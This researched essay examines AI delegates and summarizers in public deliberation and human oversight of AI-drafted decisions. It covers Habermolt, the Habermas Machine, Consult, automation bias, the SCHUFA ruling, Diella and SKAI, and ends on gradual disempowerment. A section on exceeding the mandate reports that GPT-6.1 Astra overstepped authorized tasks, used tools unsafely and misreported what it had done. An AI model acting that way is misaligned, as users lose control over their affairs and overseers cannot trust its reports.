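Delegates that report their principals' views equally well may still have unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that simulated people gave their agents and compared the group's final budget with what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less.

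Under Jarrett and colleagues' definition, a delegate that argues much better than its principal is unfaithful, because it gets her a decision she could not have got herself. This seems harsh on the nurse, who could not have attended at all. But if her delegate wins because she pays for a better model, her neighbours lose influence without changing their minds. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

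### Keeping to a view the person has dropped

A delegate that represents its principal perfectly on the day of the interview may become inaccurate later because the principal's views change. Suppose the nurse changes her mind on one topic in twenty each year, never changes it back, and never updates her delegate. After five years, the delegate would be wrong on about 23% of topics, roughly the error rate of the best Brazilian twin.

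In principle, the *Habermolt* platform handles changes of mind well. A user can edit her agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the winning statement. Deliberations don't end automatically, so a change of mind can still affect an old one. This comes close to counterfactual responsiveness, as long as users report when they change their minds.

In practice, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted. Others may not have known about it and so had no chance to object, as with the order ending the Sunday route.

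Each week, the platform emails each user about the one action by her agent that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent her. The judge compares what the agent did with the agent's notes about her, so it can catch an agent that misreads its notes but not one that follows outdated notes. If the nurse no longer supports free buses but the notes say she does, another comment in favour will look accurate to the judge.

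Even when a user corrects the notes, only her agent's future contributions change automatically. She has to find and fix the earlier ones herself, and *Habermolt* points out that this gets harder the more her agent does for her. The platform also can't distinguish a correction of the agent's misunderstanding from a change of mind. If the agent misunderstood her, its earlier contributions were wrong from the start, but if she changed her mind, she may still be content with them.

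Corrections can also fail. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

The shareholder proposal relies on similar safeguards. Representatives would notify investors of each vote and explain it, and investors could correct them. But funds vote on hundreds of shareholder resolutions a year, and few investors took even the simpler step of choosing a policy. The proposal also recommends regularly asking investors for new input, which seems more promising because it doesn't rely on them to spot mistakes. A town could go further and let a delegate's authority on a topic expire unless its principal renews it.

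People sometimes want a delegate to hold them to an earlier decision, like the man who gave his friend his passport. But they haven't given that permission to a delegate that follows an old opinion because nobody has updated its notes.

### Exceeding the mandate

A delegate can know what its principal wants and still do things she never authorized. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this reason. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe and failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done.

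OpenAI had designed the model for complex work in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and these tests did not involve voting or public debate. None of the press reports gives a rate for how often the model overstepped, so we can't estimate from them how often a delegate built on such a model would. They do show that a leading developer could not make a new model follow its instructions reliably enough to release it.

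One difficulty is that people also want agents to be persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops at every obstacle is not much use, but some obstacles are there because a person has not given permission.

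Suppose the nurse tells her delegate to do what it can to save the late bus. It could write to the council, as she expects. It could also start a petition in her name, tell a newspaper about her working hours, or trade away her vote on the school. Any of those last three might help save the bus, but she would lose control over her name, her privacy or her school vote. A test that checked only whether she got the bus decision she wanted would not detect that loss.

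A broad mandate can cause similar trouble even if the delegate never breaks a rule. On the *Habermolt* platform, agents may choose which deliberations to join, and their instructions give them a tool for starting new ones. An agent that starts a deliberation is acting within its mandate, but its user may never have wanted to raise the topic.

Requiring the delegate to ask permission before every step would solve the problem, but the nurse uses a delegate because she has no time. She could instead let it send comments freely and require it to ask before it makes a promise, reveals personal information or contacts anyone outside the council. These limits would be much safer if the delegate could not break them. For example, the council's system could accept only a comment and a vote from each delegate and refuse to recognize any trades. It could also send the nurse its own record of what it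 received, so that she doesn't have to rely on the delegate's account.

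## Does an AI summary of many views keep what people said?

The councillors read a one-page summary rather than 300 comments, so they could get the wrong idea even if every AI delegate reported its principal's view accurately. A summarizer can change their decision without misstating anybody's view. Suppose 130 comments ask for lower fares, 40 for later buses and 35 for cleaner buses, while the rest raise scattered points.

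If the summarizer merges lower fares and later buses into "better access to public transport", it reports that 170 people support something none of them quite asked for. If it drops every point with fewer than 50 comments, it leaves out later buses. Its ranking also depends on how finely it divides the comments. If it counts weekday and weekend buses separately, the 40 comments for later buses might split into 22 and 18, and both groups would rank below cleaner buses. A summary saying that some residents want later buses is accurate, but it doesn't mention that most of them live on one estate.

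A human clerk has to make the same choices, so the fair comparison is between AI summaries and the summaries people write.

### Sorting public comments

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a live consultation about how Scotland should regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. That consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

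Consult first produces a long list of themes from all the answers to a question, then condenses it. Officials who know the subject check the shorter list. A language model then assigns themes from that list to each answer. In this test, six reviewers corrected the results.

Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which falls when themes are missing or wrong. If Consult assigns two themes to an answer and the reviewer adds a third, the score is 0.8. The average was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of answers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

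Consult therefore seems to agree with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another. But the two scores come from different evaluations, and the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer, so they may have accepted some themes they would not have picked themselves. The Incubator was also evaluating its own product.

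Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and they describe Consult's rankings as nearly identical to the reviewers'. On average, a theme's rank differed by about one place between the two. But in four of the six questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places. In another question, the most common theme was different, so a minister who looked only at Consult's top concern would not have seen the reviewers' top concern. Consult counted 318 answers for its first theme and 277 for its second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329 for the same two themes.

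Consult also missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. They used the label "Other", for a reason that no theme covered, 793 times, whereas Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently recorded some people who gave an unusual reason as giving none.

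Not all of these were real omissions, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" for generally negative answers or overlooked an existing theme. When they did find a missing theme, it had usually been on the long list and was lost when Consult condensed it. Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the long list, which would be a fairly easy fix.

The reviewers hoped eventually to check only a share of the answers, but wanted more confidence in Consult first. Checking a share would work better for common views than for rare ones. If an official reads 30 of the town's 300 comments, chosen at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them asks for later buses. But if only three people have noticed that the new buses have no wheelchair ramp, the official has a 27% chance of reading any of their comments, which might be the most useful ones the council receives.

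### The Habermas Machine

In the Scottish test, officials corrected the summarizer. The residents who wrote the comments could make some of these corrections themselves, since they know what they meant. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has people correct the summaries of their own views. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

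A group usually has five members. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then writes many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the statements. The system then uses the Schulze method, the voting rule that the *Habermolt* platform also uses, to combine the predicted rankings. Under this rule, near-identical statements do not split the vote.

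The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves. They see the winner, and each privately writes a critique of it. The models use the critiques to produce and rank revised statements. The participants vote again, then choose between the original winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

People therefore vote twice on what the group thinks, but each time they choose only among statements that got through a simulated election. If the second model wrongly predicts how the nurse who works nights would vote, that election may eliminate every statement that makes free buses conditional on the late service. She can use her critique to ask for the condition again, but the revised statements must also get through a simulated election.

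To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

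Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by amateurs with a good incentive. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority. These ratings are better evidence of fidelity than the participants' preferences, because people can prefer a statement for being well written.

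Participants' critiques helped improve the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the earlier one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes did not use the critiques. Participants ranked the statements higher when it did.

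Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight minorities received. They used software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of a question. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and its weight in the first statements was also 29%. After the critiques, its weight rose to 36%, presumably because the minority had more to object to in the first statement.

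This is good evidence that the machine does not simply favor the majority's view, but the measure records which side people are on and much less about their reasons. The nurse counts as a supporter of free buses whether or not the statement mentions the late service. Jarrett and colleagues, who used a similar mediator to test AI representatives, thought it tended to leave out unusual critiques. Both findings could be true if the machine represents the minority's position fairly but drops unusual points from either side.

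Participants cannot easily make up for such an omission, because they never talk to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses ways of making AI governance more democratic, describes the process as very controlled for this reason. If the statements never mention the nurse's condition, her neighbours won't learn about it and so can't support it.

The statements also changed what people thought. Groups became less divided, with the larger side's lead over the smaller growing by about eight percentage points. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

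In a study by Tessler and colleagues, participants said at the end of two-thirds of the rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. A summarizer that moves opinion this much is also an advisor. The researchers found no significant relationship between the direction the machine's statements leaned and the direction groups moved. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from reading a good compromise rather than from anything specific to AI.

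### Larger groups

A group of five can check a summary fairly easily because each member has only four other opinions to consider. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues consider a group of a thousand. The AI might produce short, bland statements that everyone can accept, or base a statement on opinions that nobody expressed, and no participant could read enough to notice. They also warn that people may learn to exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards their own position.

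They think the simulated election could be unfair if the model predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others', for instance because those people don't write in standard English. One remedy they propose is to show participants the model's predictions about them and let them correct mistakes. The nurse could then see that the model predicts she would like free buses on any terms, and correct the prediction before it affects the result.

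One proposal for large groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could read the statement from each stage and see where a point was lost.

They present this as something to test, and the outcome could depend on who sits where. The town's 300 commenters would fill 30 tables. If the 40 who want later buses sit together, their request will appear in four tables' reports. If they are spread evenly, each table will have one or two of them, and the request could be left out of every table's report at the first stage. The council could therefore change the final statement by assigning seats, without editing any comments.

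### When predicted approval misleads

The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting how much people will like them. The *Agora* study shows how a statement can score well on such a prediction without getting better. Its platform uses voice interviews with 90 people in the US. A user writes a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The predictions matched the interviewees' own stances 82% of the time on the two policies checked, a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour and priority for domestic job applicants.

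The researchers asked 44 students to write policies on these topics that would get as much predicted support as possible. Some could click on an interviewee and hear recorded reasons for that person's view. The others saw only how support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%.

The students who heard reasons wrote statements that acknowledged other viewpoints much more often than those who saw only the numbers (0.59 compared with 0.31, out of 1). Their statements also scored higher for overall quality, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. In an interview, a student who had seen only the numbers described adding more and more words that "kind of mask the meaning" of the statement.

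The study was small, and its participants were students competing for a bonus, but the problem isn't specific to them. A model that learns to write statements with high predicted approval could also learn to mask meaning, and readers might approve of the result because each interprets it differently. The critique stage offers some protection if people notice the vagueness and object.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the description is fair. In the bus consultation, it would be more useful to report that the town wants lower fares and one estate wants later buses than to write a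 sentence everyone can endorse.

### A guarantee for large minorities

A summary can use several statements instead of forcing everyone into one. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues look for a list of statements that is guaranteed to represent every large enough group with a shared view. If *n* people get a list of *k* statements, a group is large enough when it has at least *n*/*k* members. With 300 residents and ten statements, a group needs 30 people, so the 40 who want later buses qualify. If the council asked for only five statements, a group would need 60 people, and those 40 would lose their guarantee of being represented.

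The method builds the list one statement at a time. For a list of ten statements, it looks for a statement and a group of 30 people whose least satisfied member is as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the list, assigns the 30 people to it, and repeats the search with everyone who remains.

Suppose all 40 residents would rate "run later buses" at 5 out of 7 or higher. Just before the method assigns the first of them to a statement, all 40 are still waiting, so it could pick later buses for any 30 of them, with no rating below 5. Whatever it picks instead must do at least as well, so the first resident assigned also rates her statement at 5 or higher. The same reasoning applies to any 30 of the 40. At most 29 can therefore end up with a statement they rate below 5, which leaves at least 11 who rate theirs at 5 or higher.

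Neither Consult nor the Habermas Machine provides this guarantee. It is still limited, because it does not ensure that later buses will appear on the list. The 11 residents might be assigned to a statement about lower fares that they like just as much, and the other 29 might get nothing they care about.

The proof also assumes that the method can always find the best possible statement and predict exactly how each person would rate it. In practice, language models have to do both, and they make errors. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) shows that the guaranteed rating then falls by twice the largest error in the predicted ratings, plus the amount by which the models' statement can fall short of the best one. If the largest error and the shortfall are both half a point, the 40 residents' guarantee drops from 5 to 3.5, which is below the middle of the scale. A group may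 also have to be larger to get any guarantee.

Nobody knows how large a real language model's worst error will be. If the model is usually accurate but badly misjudges people who write very short comments, those people have hardly any guarantee that the summary represents them. Asking them whether they are satisfied might not reveal the problem. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in the original study liked statements from a language model given a simple prompt about as much as those from the full method, although the simple prompt guarantees nothing.

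### Should the result be binding?

Revel and Pénigaud welcome these tools as a way for a public to understand itself. A good summary could show a divided town that most residents agree about later buses, or that they oppose a plan for different reasons. But Revel and Pénigaud think it would be "profoundly disempowering" to let such summaries settle decisions.

They first argue that a group has no single will for a machine to discover. Suppose seven residents rank free fares, later buses and a new road. Four rank them in that order. Two put later buses first, the road second and free fares last, and one puts the road first, later buses second and free fares last. Free fares win if everyone votes for a favourite. But if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, later buses win by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and a summarizer has to follow some such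 rule, even if nobody can say which.

Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare a summary to a compass, which people can consult and still choose another route. If the summary were binding, residents who disagreed with it would be opposing what was officially their own will. They also couldn't check that the model had treated every comment equally, whereas anyone can understand how a vote count treats people equally. A model can generate a plausible justification for any result, but it can't take responsibility for the result. And if people believed a system knew what they wanted better than they did, they would have little basis for overruling it.

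These objections are strong against a system whose output takes effect automatically, but much weaker if the people bound by the text vote on it first. Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, intend the machine's statements to be proposals that participants can approve or reject, and Revel and Pénigaud themselves say that a summary's legitimacy depends on people being free to do this. A resident can judge a proposal to run buses until 1 am and pay for them with higher parking charges without knowing how the software arrived at it, just as voters seldom know how clerks drafted a bill. The town would count the votes as usual and could reverse the decision by voting again.

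Keeping every summary advisory may also leave residents with less control than if their approval were binding, because the council can follow the summaries it likes and ignore the rest.

But a vote only compares the text with whatever happens if people reject it. Suppose 520 of the town's 1,000 voters prefer free buses to no change, while 600 would rather have later buses than free ones. If the summarizer proposes only free buses, that proposal passes, even though a majority would prefer later buses. Residents need a way to put a rival text on the ballot, perhaps by collecting 30 signatures. Everyone the decision binds also needs a vote, since approval by a 200-person assembly does not show that the rest of the town agrees.

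The text also has to be specific. Almost everyone would approve "better access to public transport", but whoever wrote the bus order would then make the real decision. *Habermolt* suggests that statements tend to lose some supporters when they name details. A council that wants a binding result should accept a smaller majority for a text that specifies the routes, the hours and the source of funding.

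## Who decides when an official signs what an AI prepared?

However carefully the town words its proposal, a transport officer has to turn the result into an order. In the example, he signed an order prepared by an AI agent that paid for free off-peak travel by ending the Sunday route. He had the formal authority to refuse, but the agent had already made several choices that he could not easily undo.

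Suppose the AI found six ways to pay for free buses and showed the official only the two it ranked highest, which were ending the Sunday route and raising parking charges by half. He would have preferred a small fare for visitors, which it ranked fourth, but he never learns of that option. He chooses freely, but only between the two he was shown.

The draft contains choices too. A clause on page nine sets peak hours to end at 10 am, so the nurse must pay when she goes home at eight after her night shift. An officer looking for mistakes could easily overlook the clause, because nothing in it is false.

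Defaults and deadlines can also determine what gets approved. If the council's software issues every order on Friday unless somebody objects, an officer's being off sick has the same effect as his approving them all. And if a new draft takes two weeks but the printer needs the timetable tomorrow, he will probably sign an order he doesn't much like, because refusing would delay the free buses the town voted for.

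Human staff have always shaped their superiors' decisions in these ways, which is partly why Weber thought trained officials had an advantage over their masters. An AI agent can shape many more decisions at once, which leaves the person who signs less time for each.

### Seventy-two seconds per file

In a hypothetical national benefits office, an AI system reads each application and drafts a decision, which an official signs or changes. She gets 400 files in an eight-hour day, so she has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, she gets 20 wrong drafts that day. If she catches a quarter of them, she corrects five and signs the other fifteen.

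These numbers are invented, but the pace is plausible. The reviewers in the Consult test worked even faster, although labelling a comment is easier than deciding a claim.

The official signed all fifteen wrong decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests for human control of a system. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood that behaviour and could have influenced it. The office can trace every letter to her, but she had little chance of understanding the fifteen cases in the time she had.

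Telling her to be more careful would not help much. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the office would need nine officials to check everything.

The office could still use her time better. Suppose 40 of the drafts are refusals, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them because the system tends to refuse people with unusual circumstances. Spending ten minutes on each refusal would take her six hours and forty minutes and might catch all 12 errors. She would have about 13 seconds for each of the other files, so she would in effect approve them unread. Eight people would wrongly get a benefit, but nobody would lose one because of an error she had no time to find. The office would also have to admit that the system decides the approvals.

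### Why a low rate of overruling proves little

When the official skims all 400 files, she overrules the system five times, or in 1.25% of cases. Her manager might take this low rate as a sign that the system works well.

Suppose another office has a better system, which gets only five files in 400 wrong, and an official who catches all five. She also overrules it in 1.25% of cases. The first office sends out fifteen wrong decisions a day and the second sends out none, but their overruling rates are identical. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, since an official who distrusts good drafts will reject a lot of them.

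Planted errors can show the difference between the two offices. Each office slips in some files whose right decision it already knows, attaches a wrong draft to each, and counts how many the official corrects. Given twenty planted files, the first official should correct about five and the second all twenty. Four would usually be enough, because the first official would correct all four only one time in 256. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

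The office can also use the result to estimate how many real errors the official missed. If the official corrects a quarter of the planted errors and five real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and the official missed about 15 of them.

This test works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An official who notices every misspelled name may still miss a refusal based on a misread medical report. Officials who know about the test may also pay more attention than usual, which is good for applicants as long as the testing continues. The office also has to make sure that no planted decision reaches a real applicant.

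A choice such as ending the Sunday route has no correct answer to test against. But the council could give the agent a clear instruction, such as keeping some service on Sundays, and then plant a draft that breaks it. If the officer signs that draft, his signature on the other orders is weak evidence that they follow the council's instructions.

### Evidence on human checkers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard that every regime relies on, including the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that this reliance is a mistake because people cannot reliably do the checking such rules expect of them. He also argued that the rules let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the results by pointing to the official who signs. He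 wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in those decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

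Researchers call this tendency automation bias, meaning that people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between acting on a system's bad advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. The benefits official might sign a wrong refusal, or miss a forged document because the draft doesn't mention it. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an office has some power to reduce it.

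Language models could make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that their advice comes with fluent explanations, which make it more credible. An official can more easily doubt a risk score of 7 than a paragraph on why the applicant fails the residence test, because the paragraph reads like a colleague's finished work. The explanation could help her find an error if she compares its reasons with the file, but she needs time to read both.

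Warning the official that the system makes mistakes may not be enough. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged questions with help from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, correct. The paper concludes that it is difficult to meaningfully help people in this position.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the general public, and found that the cadets had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. This is plausible, but cadets chose a military career and passed a selection process, so training may not explain the whole difference. The paper also notes that some of the risk comes from decisions at the top of an organization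 rather than from the person using the system. The benefits official, likewise, did not choose to have 400 files.

None of these studies followed serving officials as they checked a language model's drafts over months of ordinary work. The benefits official's 25% catch rate might therefore be much too low or too high for a real office. The most direct way for an office to measure its own rate would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many its officials catch.

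### When a score is the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a decision counts as automated when a person formally makes it but a machine determines it in practice. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or significantly affect the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

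SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number, and a bank could argue that its own staff made the decision. If both arguments succeeded, a refused applicant would have no automated decision to complain about.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this outcome in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The involvement of bank staff did not change the ruling if they followed the scores that closely.

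Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. But the law allows exceptions, and the law firm Michalsons reports that the court sent the case back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption covers credit scoring. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice also held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

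In the SCHUFA case, the bank's staff rarely overruled the scores, which is consistent with both accurate scores and inattentive staff. The court did not need to find out which it was, because an applicant whose score is wrong needs a way to contest it even if the scores are nearly always right. So the ruling does not show that the staff had stopped thinking, and they may have agreed with every refusal. It gives each applicant a way to object, which is closer to what Pettit wants.

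By the same reasoning, the benefits official who signs 395 of 400 drafts unchanged might not count as the one deciding. This is uncertain because SCHUFA passed its score to a separate company, while her drafts come from a system in her own office. A court would have to determine whether her decisions rest solely on the drafts. The ruling also wouldn't help passengers who lose the Sunday route, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals and the bus order applies to everyone.

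### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders and keep them entirely free of corruption. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on a government services website. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* (2025) noted that the government gave no details about human oversight or the risk that someone might manipulate the system. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella would not handle procurement alone.

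More than a year later, Diella does not seem to have taken over the tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement that was online by September 2026, says the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. In November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralized procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

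On the same occasion, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would soon handle a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to what people had heard at first, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that anyone with concerns would be able to follow it and check it manually.

If Diella has not yet awarded a tender by itself, nobody has had the chance to overrule one of its awards. Rama has promised a future right to inspect, but he did not explain who could reverse an award if an inspection found something wrong. Losing bidders should check awards much better than an official with 72 seconds, since they know the trade and have money at stake. But they have no reason to complain about a rigged tender if they helped to rig it. They may also find nothing wrong with the award if the specification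 suited only one company from the start.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. This does not show that anyone tampered with Diella. Rama had argued that Diella could be trusted because it has no personal interests, but that argument doesn't apply to the people who build and correct it.

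### A vote on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has given a formal vote to SKAI, an AI system that joined its board of directors in September 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The state, the fund's sole shareholder, appointed SKAI as an independent director, as the lawyer Yersain Ospanov explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*.

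By early January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six meetings. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes the fund's managing director for digitalization as saying that each meeting dealt with three to seven questions. SKAI gave a conclusion on each and voted for nearly all, as did the other members.

That makes between 18 and 42 votes with hardly any disagreement. SKAI may have judged each proposal on its merits, or it may have learned from the records that this board approves things. Its vote made no difference to any proposal that everyone else supported. The board has had seven human members since April 2026, so SKAI's vote could matter only if they were almost evenly divided. Its written conclusions could have more influence than its vote if the other directors read them before deciding.

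The human directors can outvote SKAI, and the state can remove it. In the first six meetings they had almost nothing to overrule. An association of minority shareholders raised a more serious challenge when it asked the financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reports that the regulator answered that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the shares.

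The fund still kept SKAI on its list of directors. A stock exchange notice from May 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), put the board at "eight people", which seems to include SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI in late August.

The regulator also pointed out that an independent director needs professional judgment and must bear personal responsibility. SKAI cannot lose a salary or a reputation. It also runs on a language model that belongs to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, so a director meant to be independent depends on a ministry of the state that appointed it.

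In November 2026, Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) reported that the authorities had detained leaders of the fund, the national railway and the uranium producer Kazatomprom. By 1 December the fund had a new head (Kemelova, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026), and the president was calling for major reform. The detentions are not evidence about how SKAI voted. But the fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent, and a count of votes in favour gives outsiders very little basis for judging whether it did.

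The fund plans to use AI well beyond one seat. In January 2026, its chief executive at the time told the government that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда* (2026). Taking part could mean anything from correcting spelling to choosing the options, so we can learn little from the figure about who will decide.

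### When the AI drafts the rule

An AI system can also draft the rules that officials apply. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws. Whoever enacts a law can still reject the draft, but an error in a rule is harder to find than an error in a case file.

A benefits office that handles 400 files a day decides about 100,000 a year. Suppose an AI drafts the rule for all of them and leaves out a condition that matters to 1% of applicants. Each year, 1,000 people will get a result the legislature did not intend. The officials will not catch this, because each decision applies the rule correctly. Planting errors in the files to test the officials would not reveal it either.

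On the other hand, more people usually read a rule than a file, and they have longer to do it. Ministers and legislators can send the rule back, courts can strike it down, and people with unusual circumstances can point out what is missing during a public consultation. But the ministry may sort their objections with a tool like Consult, which can miss the unusual ones. If the same model drafts the rule and sorts the objections, it could leave out a condition and then overlook the objections that mention it.

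A minister could guard against this by giving the same instructions to a second drafter who hasn't seen the AI's text. Where the two drafts differ, the instructions probably left a choice open, and the minister can make that choice herself. This takes more work than reading a single draft, but a ministry needs to do it only once for a rule that will decide 100,000 cases a year.

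## Would a loyal AI for every person keep people in control?

Even if engineers fixed every current problem with AI delegates, giving each person one that faithfully does what she wants might not keep people in control of their society. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, competition pushes people aside even when every AI is loyal.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is mostly wrong about this. In 2025 he debated the point online with several of the people who proposed the hypothesis. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay who shares Greenblatt's view writes that gradual disempowerment is a problem, but not really an existential threat by itself.

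Greenblatt starts from the power people already have through their savings, land, shares and votes. They often use this power badly because they lack time and knowledge, and a loyal AI would supply both. Suppose a company's board proposes to let an AI system run the company according to a mission statement, with no way for shareholders to overrule it. Each shareholder's own AI would warn her that she was about to lose her say, and she would vote against the plan. She would only have to want to keep her own power, even if she had no public spirit and no agreement with the other shareholders. If a few companies escaped their owners' control anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

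He also relies on strategy stealing, the idea that a loyal AI could do for the person it serves whatever an AI system that serves nobody could do to gain resources. If the second invests in solar farms, so can the first. People should therefore keep roughly the share of resources they started with, provided they save as much as their rivals do. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered a case where they save less. AI systems that serve nobody hold 1% of all resources and spend everything on gaining influence over the long-term future, while people hold 99% and spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI systems would end up with roughly a tenth of the influence, but this gain would happen only once and leave people with most of the power.

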